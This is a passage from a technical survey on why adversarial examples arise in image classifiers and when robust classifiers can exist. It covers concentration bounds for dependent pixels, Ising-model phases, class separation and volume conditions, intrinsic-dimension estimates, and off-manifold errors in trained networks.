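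The printed figures match the version of the theorem in which every class has at least the stated error rate. If the 15% rate applies only to all classes combined, the errors can fill one of the ten classes and half of another, which raises the limit at b = 3 from 80% to about 84%. Correcting an underestimated L would also raise the limit, so the gap between the limit and the trained networks is probably wider than the table shows.

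A loose limit could also produce such a gap. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues searched for in-distribution attacks on the same networks. For any classifier, we can imagine another that makes the same mistakes on generated images and none elsewhere. Its robustness equals the first classifier's in-distribution robustness, so the best achievable robustness is at least that high. In the experiments, in-distribution robustness was much higher than unconstrained robustness and came close to the theoretical limit, especially on ImageNet10. But finding these attacks is a difficult optimisation problem, and any attacks the search missed would make the networks look more robust than they are.

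Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claimed inevitability of adversarial examples does not apply to real image distributions. Their numbers support only the narrower claim that Gaussian concentration does not explain why the trained networks fail at these values of L. Other methods estimate concentration from the data, without a generator.

### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models, which have largely replaced GANs as image generators, turn noise into an image through many small steps. When the steps add no fresh noise, the process is a single map g with as many latent coordinates as pixel values, so the lower bound on L derived from k = 100 no longer applies. None of the 2025 and 2026 estimates for these models gives the L required in the robustness bound.

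Stéphanovitch (2026), in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, proved that the ideal map has a finite L for a broad class of distributions whose possible inputs form a convex set. Images in separated classes do not form a convex set, so the theorem does not cover them. The result is also limited to the ideal map and does not include a measured L for a trained image model.

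Most measurements cover only part of the map. *Universal Local Error and Realized Amplification for the First-Order EDM Predictor* (2026) tests a CIFAR-10 diffusion model at 128 noisy test images per noise level, and *FlowADMM* (2026) examines the last tenth of the path in a model of faces. Both papers say they do not bound the global constant L. *Ergodic Trajectory Design by Learned Pushforward Maps* (2026) estimates L at 1.6 to 3.8 for complete flow maps, but those maps are used to plan trajectories rather than generate images.

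The variance of the data sets a minimum for L, because the variance of the images in any direction is at most L². For CIFAR-10, *Fractals made Practical* (Dooms, 2026) reports variances of up to 44 within single 8 × 8 patches, so L must be at least 6.6 in that paper's pixel units.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, L would have to be at most 0.11 to go from 1% error to 99% risk at the benchmark budget of 0.5. The standard deviation of the images' average brightness would then be at most about half a grey level.

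## Pixel grids in which neighbours depend on each other

The copied coin is the simplest image distribution for which the blow-up argument fails. One fair coin flip makes all n pixels black or all of them white. The concentration function stays at 1/2 until b reaches n, and the average brightness is always 0 or 1, although its mean is 1/2. *Metric and Mixing Sufficient Conditions for Concentration of Measure* (Kontorovich, 2018) describes the example as a chain in which each coordinate repeats the one before it.

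If the coin instead lands white 1% of the time and the classifier mislabels the white image, the adversarial risk is 1% for every budget below n. Enlarged MNIST digits contain the same copying within each block of pixels. In less extreme images, neighbouring pixels tend to agree, and the blow-up argument can still hold under some dependence of this kind.

### The price of dependence

McDiarmid's inequality fails for dependent pixels because revealing one of them also changes what to expect of the pixels still hidden. Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method*, put a limit on this effect. For two positions i < j, they fix the pixels before i, compare two possible values of pixel i, and ask how far apart the two resulting distributions of all the pixels from j onwards are. They use total variation distance, which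 is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let τᵢⱼ be the largest distance that any choice of earlier pixels and of the two values can produce, and let

$$M = \max_i \Big(1 + \sum_{j>i} \tau_{ij}\Big).$$

Revealing a pixel then changes the expected distance by at most M. Independent pixels have M = 1 and the copied coin has M = n. For any function f that changes by at most 1 when a single coordinate changes, Kontorovich and Ramanan's theorem gives

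$$\Pr\big[\,|f - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-t^2/(2nM^2)}.$$

The factor of 2 in front covers both tails. Taking f to be the distance to the error region and using one tail at a time, as with McDiarmid's inequality, gives a sufficient budget of

$$b = M\sqrt{2n}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\eta}} + \sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\gamma}}\right).$$

Dependence therefore multiplies the budget by M. Going from 1% error to 99% risk takes 6.07M√n changes. For independent pixels, this is twice the number that McDiarmid's inequality gives. Kontorovich and Raginsky (2016), in *Concentration of Measure without Independence*, derived a form of the bound whose constant is sharp in the independent case. Using this form halves every budget.

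| Budget from 1% to 99% | n = 784, 2008 constant | n = 784, sharp constant | n = 150,528, 2008 constant | n = 150,528, sharp constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1 | 170 (22%) | 85 (11%) | 2,350 (1.6%) | 1,180 (0.8%) |
| M = 2 | 340 (43%) | 170 (22%) | 4,710 (3.1%) | 2,350 (1.6%) |
| M = 10 | 1,700 (more than n) | 850 (more than n) | 23,500 (16%) | 11,800 (7.8%) |

With M = 10, the budget still grows like √n, but at MNIST's size both versions allow the attacker to change more pixels than the image has. The guarantee is vacuous until n exceeds about 3,700, or 920 with the sharp constant.

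### Chains of pixels

In a Markov chain, each pixel depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. If each pixel differs from its predecessor with probability q ≤ 1/2, Kontorovich and Ramanan's bound for Markov chains gives M ≤ 1/(2q), which is half the average length of a run of one colour. A bound of 2 corresponds to runs of 4 pixels on average, and a bound of 10 to runs of 20.

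The bound is loose for such chains. With runs of 20 and n = 784, the number of white pixels has a standard deviation of about 61, so expanding the darkest 1% of images to cover 99% takes about 280 changes. Any valid guarantee must be at least that high, but 850 is three times as high. Revealing the pixels in blocks, as Kontorovich and Raginsky do in an extension of a result by Paulin, lowers the bound. Changing a block of eight pixels alters at most eight pixels inside it and, on average, at most nine after it. The same argument then gives a budget of about 510, which is less than the 784 pixels in the image.

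Chazottes, Gallo and Takahashi (2020), in *Optimal Gaussian concentration bounds for stochastic chains of unbounded memory*, study sequences in which each new symbol can depend on the entire past. Let s be the sum, over all past positions, of the largest effect that changing the symbol there can have on the distribution of the next symbol. If s < 1, dependence multiplies the budget for independent symbols by at most 1/(1 − s). The threshold of 1 cannot be raised, because some chains with s above 1 but arbitrarily close to it have no bound of this kind.

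### Random permutations

A distribution can concentrate even when M is large. One example is a picture with 784 pixels, all of different grey levels, shuffled uniformly at random. Any 783 pixels determine the last one, and M is 1 + n/2, or 393 for n = 784, so Kontorovich and Ramanan's bound is useless here.

The shuffled pictures still concentrate. Suppose the next pixel to be revealed could be light or dark. Swapping those two grey levels pairs each completion of the picture in the first case with one in the second, and the two differ in exactly two places. Revealing a pixel therefore changes the expected distance to any set by at most 2. This doubles McDiarmid's bound on the number of pixel changes needed to go from 1% to 99%, bringing it to 170 of the 784 pixels. Kontorovich and Raginsky list Maurey's inequality for permutations among the earliest concentration results for distributions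 that are not product measures.

M is so large here because τᵢⱼ measures differences anywhere from position j to the end. Even a change in only the last pixel therefore counts toward τᵢⱼ for every earlier position j.

The same flaw makes M a poor measure for two-dimensional images. When a 28 × 28 image is read row by row, the pixel directly below a given pixel comes 28 places later. Suppose that changing a pixel can shift the distribution of the one below it by a total variation distance of τ. All 28 coefficients up to that position are then at least τ, so M is at least 1 + 28τ, and at τ = 0.3 even the sharp bound gives a budget large enough to change every pixel. In larger square images M grows at least like τ√n, so the budget stays above a fraction 3.03τ of the pixels at every size. A useful bound for grids must account for which pixels are neighbours.

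### The Ising model as a toy image

The Ising model, which physicists introduced to describe magnets, is the standard example of a grid with dependent neighbours. Each pixel xᵢ is +1 (white) or −1 (black), and the probability of an image is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(J \sum_{i \sim j} x_i x_j\Big),$$

where the sum runs over pairs of adjacent pixels. The coupling J sets how strongly neighbours prefer to agree. At J = 0 the pixels are independent. A pixel with four white neighbours is white with probability 69% at J = 0.1 and 98% at J = 0.5.

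For weak coupling, one can use a condition due to Dobrushin. Let c be the sum, over a pixel's neighbours, of the largest effect that changing each neighbour alone can have on the pixel's distribution. If c is below 1, concentration holds. In the Ising model, each of the four neighbours contributes at most tanh J, so the condition holds for J below 0.255, as Chazottes, Collet and Redig (2017) note in *On concentration inequalities and their applications for Gibbs measures in lattice systems*. With Kontorovich and Raginsky's constant, the bound on the number of changes is 1/(1 − c) times the bound for independent pixels. For a 28 × 28 image, going from 1% to 99% then takes at most 141 changes at J = 0.1 and 404 at J = 0.2. From about J = 0.23, the bound exceeds the number of pixels.

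Dobrushin's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chazottes, Moles and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian concentration and uniqueness of equilibrium states in lattice systems*, combine several earlier results to cover every J below the critical coupling, ln(1 + √2)/2 ≈ 0.4407. Below it, the model satisfies a Gaussian concentration bound. This means that there is a constant D, the same for every image size, such that

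$$\Pr[f \ge \mathbb{E}f + u] \le e^{-u^2/(4Dn)}$$

for every f that changes by at most 1 per pixel. Independent pixels satisfy it with D = 1/8. Near the critical coupling these results do not come with an explicit D, so they give no budget for an image of a particular size.

A Gaussian bound implies the blowing-up property. This property holds if, for every fraction ε, there is a δ > 0 such that, in large enough images, any set with probability at least e^(−δn) has probability at least 1 − ε after it is expanded by εn pixels. The proof again applies the bound to the distance from the set, and δ = ε²/(9D) is enough. The property is stronger than the adversarial theorem needs for a classifier with a fixed error rate, because it also covers error rates that shrink exponentially with n.

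### Two phases

Above the critical coupling, the Ising model on an infinite grid has two phases, one mostly white and the other mostly black. Both obey the same rule for how a pixel depends on its neighbours. Onsager's exact formula gives the average pixel value, or magnetisation, in the white phase:

$$\left(1 - \sinh(2J)^{-4}\right)^{1/8}.$$

At J = 0.5 this is 0.91, so about 96% of the pixels are white in one phase and 4% in the other.

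Suppose an image is a 28 × 28 window cut from one of the two phases, chosen with equal probability. Typical images of the two phases differ in about 91% of their pixels, or 714 of 784. If a classifier mislabels the typical black-phase images, its error region has nearly half of the probability, but an attacker must change about 714 pixels to move a typical white-phase image into it. Even if the error region includes every image with a black majority, the attacker must still change about 357 pixels. If the pixels were independent, Talagrand's bound would guarantee that about 64 changes are enough to reach an error region of probability one half from 99% of images. The two phases act like the separated components of a mixture, even though the model is defined by a rule that involves only adjacent pixels.

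Adjacent pixels agree about 94% of the time in the grid at J = 0.5 and 95% of the time in the chain with runs of 20, but only the chain concentrates, so the rate of agreement alone doesn't determine whether a model concentrates. A chain can switch colour with a single disagreement, however long the next run is. In a grid, a black region inside a white image has disagreements all along its edge, so large regions of the opposite colour are rare and one colour can dominate an image of any size.

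At the critical coupling there is only one phase, but Chazottes and colleagues show that the Gaussian bound already fails. The bound would limit the variance of the number of white pixels to a constant times n, but at this coupling the variance grows faster. Correlations decay with distance r as r^(−1/4), so the standard deviation of the count grows like n^(15/16). An attacker needs a budget of that order to expand the darkest 1% of images to 99%. As a fraction of the image, the budget shrinks like n^(−1/16), so using 192 times as many pixels lowers that fraction by less than a third.

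The Ising model still has the blowing-up property at this point. Van den Berg and Steif (1999) observe in *On the Existence and Nonexistence of Finitary Codings* that the model has this property whenever there is a single phase.

### Why Gaussian concentration allows only one phase

Above the critical coupling, each phase on its own also violates the Gaussian bound, so the failure there does not come only from mixing the two phases.

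Inverting every pixel in a w × w square of a white-phase image affects only the 4w neighbouring pairs that cross the square's edge, because pairs inside it still agree or disagree as before. Each crossing pair changes the image's probability by a factor of at most e^(2J), so at J = 0.5 the inverted images together have at least e^(−4w) times the probability of the originals. Most of the originals were nearly all white inside the square, so a nearly all-black square has a probability of roughly e^(−4w) or more. A Gaussian bound would limit the probability of a brightness change this large to e^(−κw²) for some constant κ > 0. For any such κ, this limit falls below the actual probability once w is large enough, so the Gaussian bound cannot hold.

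Van den Berg and Steif describe the same mechanism for other models. If two phases obey the same local rule, the pixels around the edge of a square in one phase can by chance look like the other phase, and the interior then takes on that phase too. The probability of this depends on the square's perimeter, not its area.

Chazottes and colleagues proved a general theorem from this, that when several translation-invariant phases (equilibrium states, in the physics literature) share a rule, none of them satisfies a Gaussian concentration bound. In *Relative entropy, Gaussian concentration and uniqueness of equilibrium states*, Chazottes and Redig (2021) gave a shorter proof that also allows grey levels from a continuous range. They showed that if a distribution μ satisfies a Gaussian bound, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence per pixel of any other translation-invariant distribution ν from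 μ is at least a constant times the squared distance between them. Two phases of the same rule differ only through what happens at the edge of the window, so their divergence per pixel tends to zero as the window grows. If one of them satisfied a Gaussian bound, the distance between them would therefore be zero and they would be the same phase. The converse is false, because the critical Ising model has only one phase but satisfies no Gaussian bound.

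### Inside one phase

A classifier that errs on a fixed share of white-phase images is still vulnerable when the coupling is strong. In their 2017 paper, Chazottes and colleagues give a weaker bound for a single phase, which holds once J exceeds some threshold above the critical coupling:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f - \mathbb{E}f| \ge u\,\big] \le 4\exp\left(-k\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt n}\right)^r\right),$$

where k > 0 and r lies strictly between 0 and 1, and both depend on J. They use it to show that any set with half of the phase's probability covers nearly all of it after expanding by a small fraction of the pixels. For an error region of probability η, the same reasoning gives a budget of

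$$\sqrt n\left[\left(\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{4}{\eta}\right)^{1/r} + \left(\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\right)^{1/r}\right].$$

So for fixed η and γ, the budget still grows like √n. The paper doesn't give values for k, r or the threshold, so it is unclear what the result implies for 784 pixels, or whether it applies at J = 0.5.

Very accurate classifiers are more robust than they would be with independent pixels. Suppose the only errors in the white phase are on the rare images that look like the black phase. By the inversion argument, the error rate can be as high as about e^(−4√n) at J = 0.5, and reaching an error from a typical image still requires changing 91% of its pixels. Under a Gaussian bound, errors could be that far away only if the error rate fell exponentially in n rather than √n. Each phase therefore lacks the blowing-up property, even though sets of fixed probability expand.

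### Which stationary processes blow up

Marton and Shields (1994), in *The positive-divergence and blowing-up properties*, settled which stationary random sequences with finitely many symbols have the blowing-up property. Van den Berg and Steif note that the proof extends to grids. A process has the property if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a Bernoulli shift, which means that a reversible, translation-invariant code turns it into independent draws.
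2. The frequency of every finite pattern converges exponentially fast. In an image with n pixels, the chance that it misses its expected value by a fixed amount falls like e^(−δn) for some δ > 0.
3. The information per pixel, −ln μ(x)/n, converges to the entropy rate just as quickly.

The copied coin fails the second condition because the frequency of white pixels never approaches one half. The white phase of the Ising model is a Bernoulli shift at every coupling, so one can encode it as independent noise and decode it without loss. Yet above the critical coupling it doesn't blow up, because black squares are too common for the second condition to hold.

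The code for that phase must use noise from arbitrarily far away. Marton and Shields proved that the blowing-up property carries over from independent noise when the code is finitary, meaning that a finite stretch of noise, of variable length, determines each symbol. Van den Berg and Steif constructed a finitary code for the Ising model below the critical coupling and proved that none exists above it.

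Even when each pixel depends on only a few nearby noise values, the budget can exceed the number of pixels in an MNIST-sized image. Suppose each pixel of a 28 × 28 image is a function of a 3 × 3 patch of independent noise. The image then depends on 900 noise values, each of which can affect up to nine pixels. McDiarmid's inequality gives a budget of 819 changes, but the image has only 784 pixels. For a 224 × 224 black-and-white image, the same calculation gives about 6,170 changes, or 12% of the pixels.

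## Data confined to a small volume

The theorems so far start from a distribution and show how far an attacker must move an input. Pal and colleagues instead assumed that a robust classifier exists and proved that at least one class must then have nearly all its probability on a set of very small volume. They also gave a condition that guarantees a robust classifier exists, and examples that meet it in any number of dimensions.

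### Why robustness requires a small volume

In this setting, inputs lie in a Euclidean ball of radius 1, and an attack succeeds if the classifier gives the altered input any label other than the original's true one. Suppose a classifier's adversarial risk at budget b is at most δ. The overall risk is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a risk of at most δ. Let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's label, and let the core of A be the set of points for which everything within distance b is also in A. A member of the class is safe only if it lies in the core, so the core holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability.

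The Brunn–Minkowski inequality limits the volume of the core. For two sets E and F, let E + F be the set of all sums of a point in E and a point in F. The inequality states that

$$\mathrm{Vol}(E+F)^{1/n} \ge \mathrm{Vol}(E)^{1/n} + \mathrm{Vol}(F)^{1/n}.$$

Take E to be the core and F to be a ball of radius b around the origin. Every sum then lies in A, so the left side is at most Vol(A)^(1/n). The last term is b times the corresponding root of the unit ball's volume, which is at least b·Vol(A)^(1/n) because A fits inside the unit ball. Rearranging gives

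$$\mathrm{Vol}(\text{core}) \le (1-b)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \le e^{-bn}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

If K classes are equally common, each has a risk of at most Kδ, so at least 1 − Kδ of its probability lies on such a set.

This condition is weaker than it looks. The pixel cube of CIFAR-10 fits in a ball of radius 27.7, so the benchmark budget of 0.5 corresponds to b = 0.018. With n = 3,072, the core then has at most 5 × 10⁻²⁵ of the volume of A. But the proof also assumes that no input lies within b of the ball's edge, and removing this outer shell shrinks the ball's volume by the same factor. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the remaining ball, of radius 27.2, except for an empty slab of thickness 1 through the centre, and the pieces on either side of the slab are the two classes. Each class fills about 15% of the smaller ball, yet no change smaller than 0.5 moves an input across a flat boundary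 halfway between them.

The bound also depends on the classifier through Vol(A). Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always predicts "dog" has an adversarial risk of 5% at any budget. Its region A is the whole ball, so the theorem implies nothing about the dogs beyond the proof's assumptions.

### Separation between the classes

Small volume does not guarantee robustness, because two classes may occupy the same small set, and then even an accurate classifier may not exist. The stronger condition also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a fraction ρ of the class may lie within 2b of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has an adversarial risk of at most δ + ρ.

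That classifier gives label k to every point within b of Sₖ but not within b of any other class's set. If a point in Sₖ is more than 2b from the other sets, a change of at most b leaves it within b of Sₖ and more than b from the others, so it keeps its label.

The proof makes no use of volume. Separation is enough, and the small volume then follows from the earlier theorem.

In general, no construction can replace 2b with b, although Pal and colleagues suggest that a better one might. If each class is a single image and the two images are 1.5b apart, an attacker can turn either into the image halfway between them. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it fails on at least one of the two classes.

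### A peaked class on the sphere

Their main example uses the unit sphere, with distances measured along its surface. Class 1 lies in the cap within 0.1 of a pole, and class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The points at distance θ from the pole form a ring whose area is proportional to sinⁿ⁻²θ, so if class 1 were uniform, most of its points would lie near the edge of the cap. Its density is instead proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²θ, which cancels this effect and makes the distance from the pole uniform between 0 and 0.1.

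A classifier that labels the cap as class 1 and everything else as class 2 makes no errors on unaltered inputs. An attacker with budget b can push a point of class 1 out of the cap only if that point lies within b of the edge, so the vulnerable share of the class is b/0.1 for b up to 0.1. At b = 0.01 this is 10%, whether n is 100 or a million. If class 1 were uniform over the cap, more than 99.99% of it would be vulnerable under the same classifier at n = 100.

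Moving the boundary makes the classifier much more robust. Almost all of class 2 lies near the equator, so a classifier can label everything within 0.5 of the pole as class 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. With n = 100, an attack of size 0.3 can then cause errors on none of class 1 and less than 10⁻¹⁵ of class 2. This classifier would work equally well if class 1 were uniform over its cap.

The shape of the density matters more when there is no room to move the boundary away from either class. Pal and colleagues also consider classes that peak at opposite poles. Suppose each class fills a hemisphere and its distance from its own pole is uniformly distributed. With a boundary along the equator, an attack of size b can then push a share 2b/π of each class across it, or 6.4% at b = 0.1. If the classes were instead uniform over their hemispheres, an attack of the same size could push nearly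 every input across the boundary at n = 3,072.

None of this contradicts the impossibility theorems. The peak-density bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for class 1, because that class's density is infinite at the pole. The blow-up theorem requires concentration, which class 1 lacks. Expanding the half of the class nearest the pole by b adds only b/0.1 to its probability. Class 2 concentrates, but the classifier's errors there are too rare for a small expansion to cover much of the class.

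### Two crossing slabs

Robustness is also possible when the classes overlap slightly. In another example from the same paper, inputs lie in a cube where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1. Class 1 is uniform over a slab of thickness t around x₁ = 0, and class 2 over a slab of the same thickness around x₂ = 0. The slabs cross where x₁ and x₂ are both near zero.

With the classifier from the separation proof, a member of class 1 is in danger only if its second coordinate is within t/2 + 2b of zero. The share in danger is therefore at most

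$$\frac{t}{2} + 2b,$$

and the same holds for class 2. For very thin slabs and b = 0.01, this is 2% in any dimension. A classifier that simply compares |x₁| with |x₂| does a little better, with about 1.4b in danger, because an attacker must move diagonally to make the two equal.

A slab of fixed thickness t fills a fraction t/2 of the cube for every n, so its volume is not exponentially small in n. Pal and colleagues write t as e^(−α) and give the exponent as α/n − 1, which is positive only when α exceeds n. The robustness comes from most of each slab being far from the crossing, so it does not require slabs this thin.

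Each slab still concentrates along its long directions. If a classifier errs on 1% of class 1, then 99% of the class lies within a Euclidean distance of about 3.7 from an error. But the two classes are much closer together than that, since a change of about 0.71 can take any member of one class across the boundary.

### A certified classifier for digits

Pal and colleagues also built a practical classifier for data near several low-dimensional subspaces, one for each class. It approximates an image by a weighted sum of a few training images, penalizing both large weights and reconstruction error.

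An equivalent calculation uses a polytope, a solid with flat faces, made up of the points d that satisfy |⟨sᵢ, d⟩| ≤ 1 for every training image sᵢ. The classifier multiplies the new image by a constant and finds the point of the polytope nearest to the result. The training images with |⟨sᵢ, d⟩| = 1 at that point then vote on the label. All images that lead to the same face of the polytope get the same vote, so the classifier can certify a region around each image where the label provably cannot change. This region is a polyhedron that can extend without limit in some directions.

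They trained the classifier on 10,000 MNIST digits, with every image scaled to length 1, and it was about 97% accurate. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image and certifies a ball around it. In a test on 100 digits, smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at about b = 0.06. They also attacked the smoothed network directly, using only changes inside the polyhedra, and its actual accuracy fell below 10% at about b = 0.4. These attacks cannot change the new classifier's answer.

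This comparison favours the new classifier, because the attacker had to stay inside the regions where it is certified. A separate attack without this restriction fooled it. The two kinds of certificate are also hard to compare, because finding the largest ball inside a polyhedron takes too much computation in practice. The CIFAR-10 experiments used features computed by another network, and the paper leaves open whether small changes to the pixels could greatly alter those features.

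### How many dimensions images have

Estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the data, are evidence that natural images occupy a small volume. If data fill a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within distance r of a point grows like r^d, so the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours give an estimate of d.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used this method to estimate intrinsic dimensions of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates. To check the method, they generated dog pictures with a GAN while varying only 10 latent coordinates, and the estimates were close to 10.

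*3L-D* (2026), a paper on low-light photographs, notes that such estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high. *Diffusion Models Encode the Intrinsic Dimension of Data Manifolds* (Stanczuk, Batzolis and colleagues, 2024) introduces an alternative based on diffusion models. Close to the data surface, the model's correction for noise points straight back towards the surface, and the number of independent directions among these corrections shows how many fewer dimensions the surface has than the space around it. According to *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025), this method gives 66 dimensions for images of the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

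Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension disagree widely. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight of them to images of the digit 1 and got estimates from 8 to 85. On pictures of a sculpted face that vary in only three ways (two for the camera position and one for the lighting), the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26. A single number may also be a poor summary of a dataset, since Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) found in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that the local dimension varies significantly with an image's content.

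These differences in dimension hardly affect the volume condition, because surfaces with 8 and 152 dimensions both have zero volume in a 784-dimensional space. Dimension matters more for how well the data concentrate. If a class were a flat Gaussian with equal variance in d directions, going from 1% error to 99% risk would take a perturbation of 71% of the typical length at d = 43 and 38% at d = 152. Image surfaces are curved and uneven, so these figures are only a rough guide.

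Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that individual classes take up little of their dataset's space. At 32 × 32 pixels, the box around an average VegSeed class had about e^(−1,100) of the volume of the box around the whole dataset, though this figure is rough because of the altered copies. They consider it generally intractable to check whether real image classes are also separated.

### Measured distances between classes

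According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), Brown and colleagues found evidence in 2023 that different classes of images lie on disconnected surfaces, often with different dimensions. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart the available images of different classes are. For each image, they found the ℓ∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label. The table compares the smallest distances with 2b, the separation that a robust classifier needs.

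| | Budget b | 2b | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: two copies of the same picture with conflicting labels, and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similar gaps for Tiny ImageNet under several distances.

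Yang and colleagues proved that if any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. It chooses the class of the nearest possible image. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class.

But gaps between sampled images are weak evidence about all possible images. Suppose someone generates 60,000 images of random static with 3,072 coordinates and labels them by coin flips. The closest two images would differ by about 0.92 in at least one coordinate, a much larger gap than in CIFAR-10. Yet the two classes have identical distributions, so no classifier can do better than chance on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions while their measurements concern finite datasets. They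 argue that images close to another class must be rare because none appear in the test sets, but none would appear in a test set of random static either.

Classifiers can learn to recognise new examples of real images, unlike static, but robustness carries over to new images less well than accuracy does. In the same study, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of training images under attack, but only 44% of test images. Its test accuracy without an attack was 84%. Choosing the class of the nearest training image may not help either. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be far from other classes and also far from the known examples of its own class.

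The size of the gap does not determine how robust a trained network is. Ding and colleagues made three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes. Networks trained on the blurred version had 91.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 94.6% and 98.6% for the other two. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers have no standard way to measure class separation in a real dataset.

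### Finding the classifier, and human vision

The theorem of Pal and colleagues gives no general method for learning a robust classifier from examples, even if the classes are well separated. The sets of cat and dog images may be so complicated that a network can approximate them well enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a problem where, as Yang and colleagues describe it, finding a robust and accurate classifier takes far more computation than finding one that is merely accurate.

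The main argument that a robust classifier exists for photographs is still that people seem robust. Pal and colleagues take this as evidence that classes such as dogs and cats are separated. Strictly, it shows only that dogs are more than b from cats, whereas the theorem requires 2b. Pal and colleagues also point out that people seem hard to fool even though they make mistakes, such as reading a badly written 5 as a 6. This suggests that digits do not concentrate at the scale of small changes.

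But people may be less robust than they seem. Attackers find a network's weaknesses by computing how each pixel affects its output, and nobody can do the same for a person's visual system, so small changes that would fool people could exist undiscovered. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that some adversarial examples fool both computer vision systems and people who see them only briefly. Pal and colleagues cite this work when they call human robustness imperfect.

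## Errors that lie off the image manifold

Well-separated classes allow a robust classifier, but training may produce a fragile one whose errors fall on inputs that the data distribution never produces. The blow-up argument does not apply to these errors because the error region has probability 0. Suppose the last coordinate of every image is exactly 0, and a classifier is right when that coordinate is below 0.001 and wrong otherwise. The classifier makes no mistakes on test data, but an attacker can fool it on every image by adding 0.001 to that coordinate, so the error region expanded by 0.001 has probability 1.

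The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface that the data occupy. An on-manifold adversarial example lies on this surface, so the data distribution could have produced it, while an off-manifold example lies outside it. An off-manifold input may have no true label, so an attack there succeeds if the classifier gives the altered input a label other than the original's true one. If the data do not concentrate, on-manifold errors can be far from most images, but this does not protect against off-manifold errors.

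### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that ordinary training can leave such errors close to the data. Their network has H hidden units and computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x),$$

and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. Each coordinate of the weight vectors wᵢ starts as an independent Gaussian with variance 1/n. The output weights uᵢ are randomly set to 1/√H or −1/√H and stay fixed. Gradient descent then trains the wᵢ on inputs that all lie in a linear subspace P of dimension n − ℓ. The theorem needs no assumption about how many training inputs there are or how they are arranged within P.

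Each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs, which lies in P. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to P therefore keeps its random starting value. Its dot product with any input in P is zero, so it doesn't affect the output on the data, but it does affect the output when an attacker moves an input out of P.

If k hidden units are active at an input x in P, the slope of f in the directions perpendicular to P is at least

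$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2Hn}}$$

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights. With n = 784, a 32-dimensional subspace and half the units active, this is 0.49, and the typical value is 0.69. If the slope stays the same along the way, a change of about 1.4 times |f(x)| flips the label.

The slope can change, however, because hidden units switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a specific perturbation. They add up the perpendicular parts of all the weight vectors whose uᵢ favours the other label and subtract those of the rest. Independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each unit responds mainly to its own term in this sum. The perturbation raises the input to every unit that favours the other label and does not raise the input to any unit that favours the current one. Its direction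 depends only on the current label, so the same direction works for every input with that label. If k′ of the active units favour the other label, the required size is at most

$$8\sqrt{2}\;|f(x)|\,\frac{H}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{n}{\ell}}.$$

An input whose coordinates are of order 1 has length of order √n. The outputs on the training inputs closest to the decision boundary grow much more slowly with n, because the training signal is negligible once these outputs reach about log²n. If ℓ is a fixed fraction of n and k′ is a fixed fraction of H, the ratio of the perturbation's length to the length of such an input goes to zero as n grows.

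The explicit bound is weak at realistic sizes. In the example with n = 784, if a quarter of the units are active and favour the other label, the bound allows a perturbation as long as 46|f(x)|, while a typical input has length 28. The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(H − 1) ln(H²n), which permits only three hidden units at n = 784 and about 200 at n = 150,528. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of their proof, and they saw the same effect in experiments with larger and deeper networks.

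### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

Because the slope comes from the starting weights, smaller starting weights reduce it. If their standard deviation is 1/(n√2) instead of 1/√n, the perpendicular slope at an input is at most 1/√n. When the output is about 1, this corresponds to a perturbation of order √n, which is about the length of the input.

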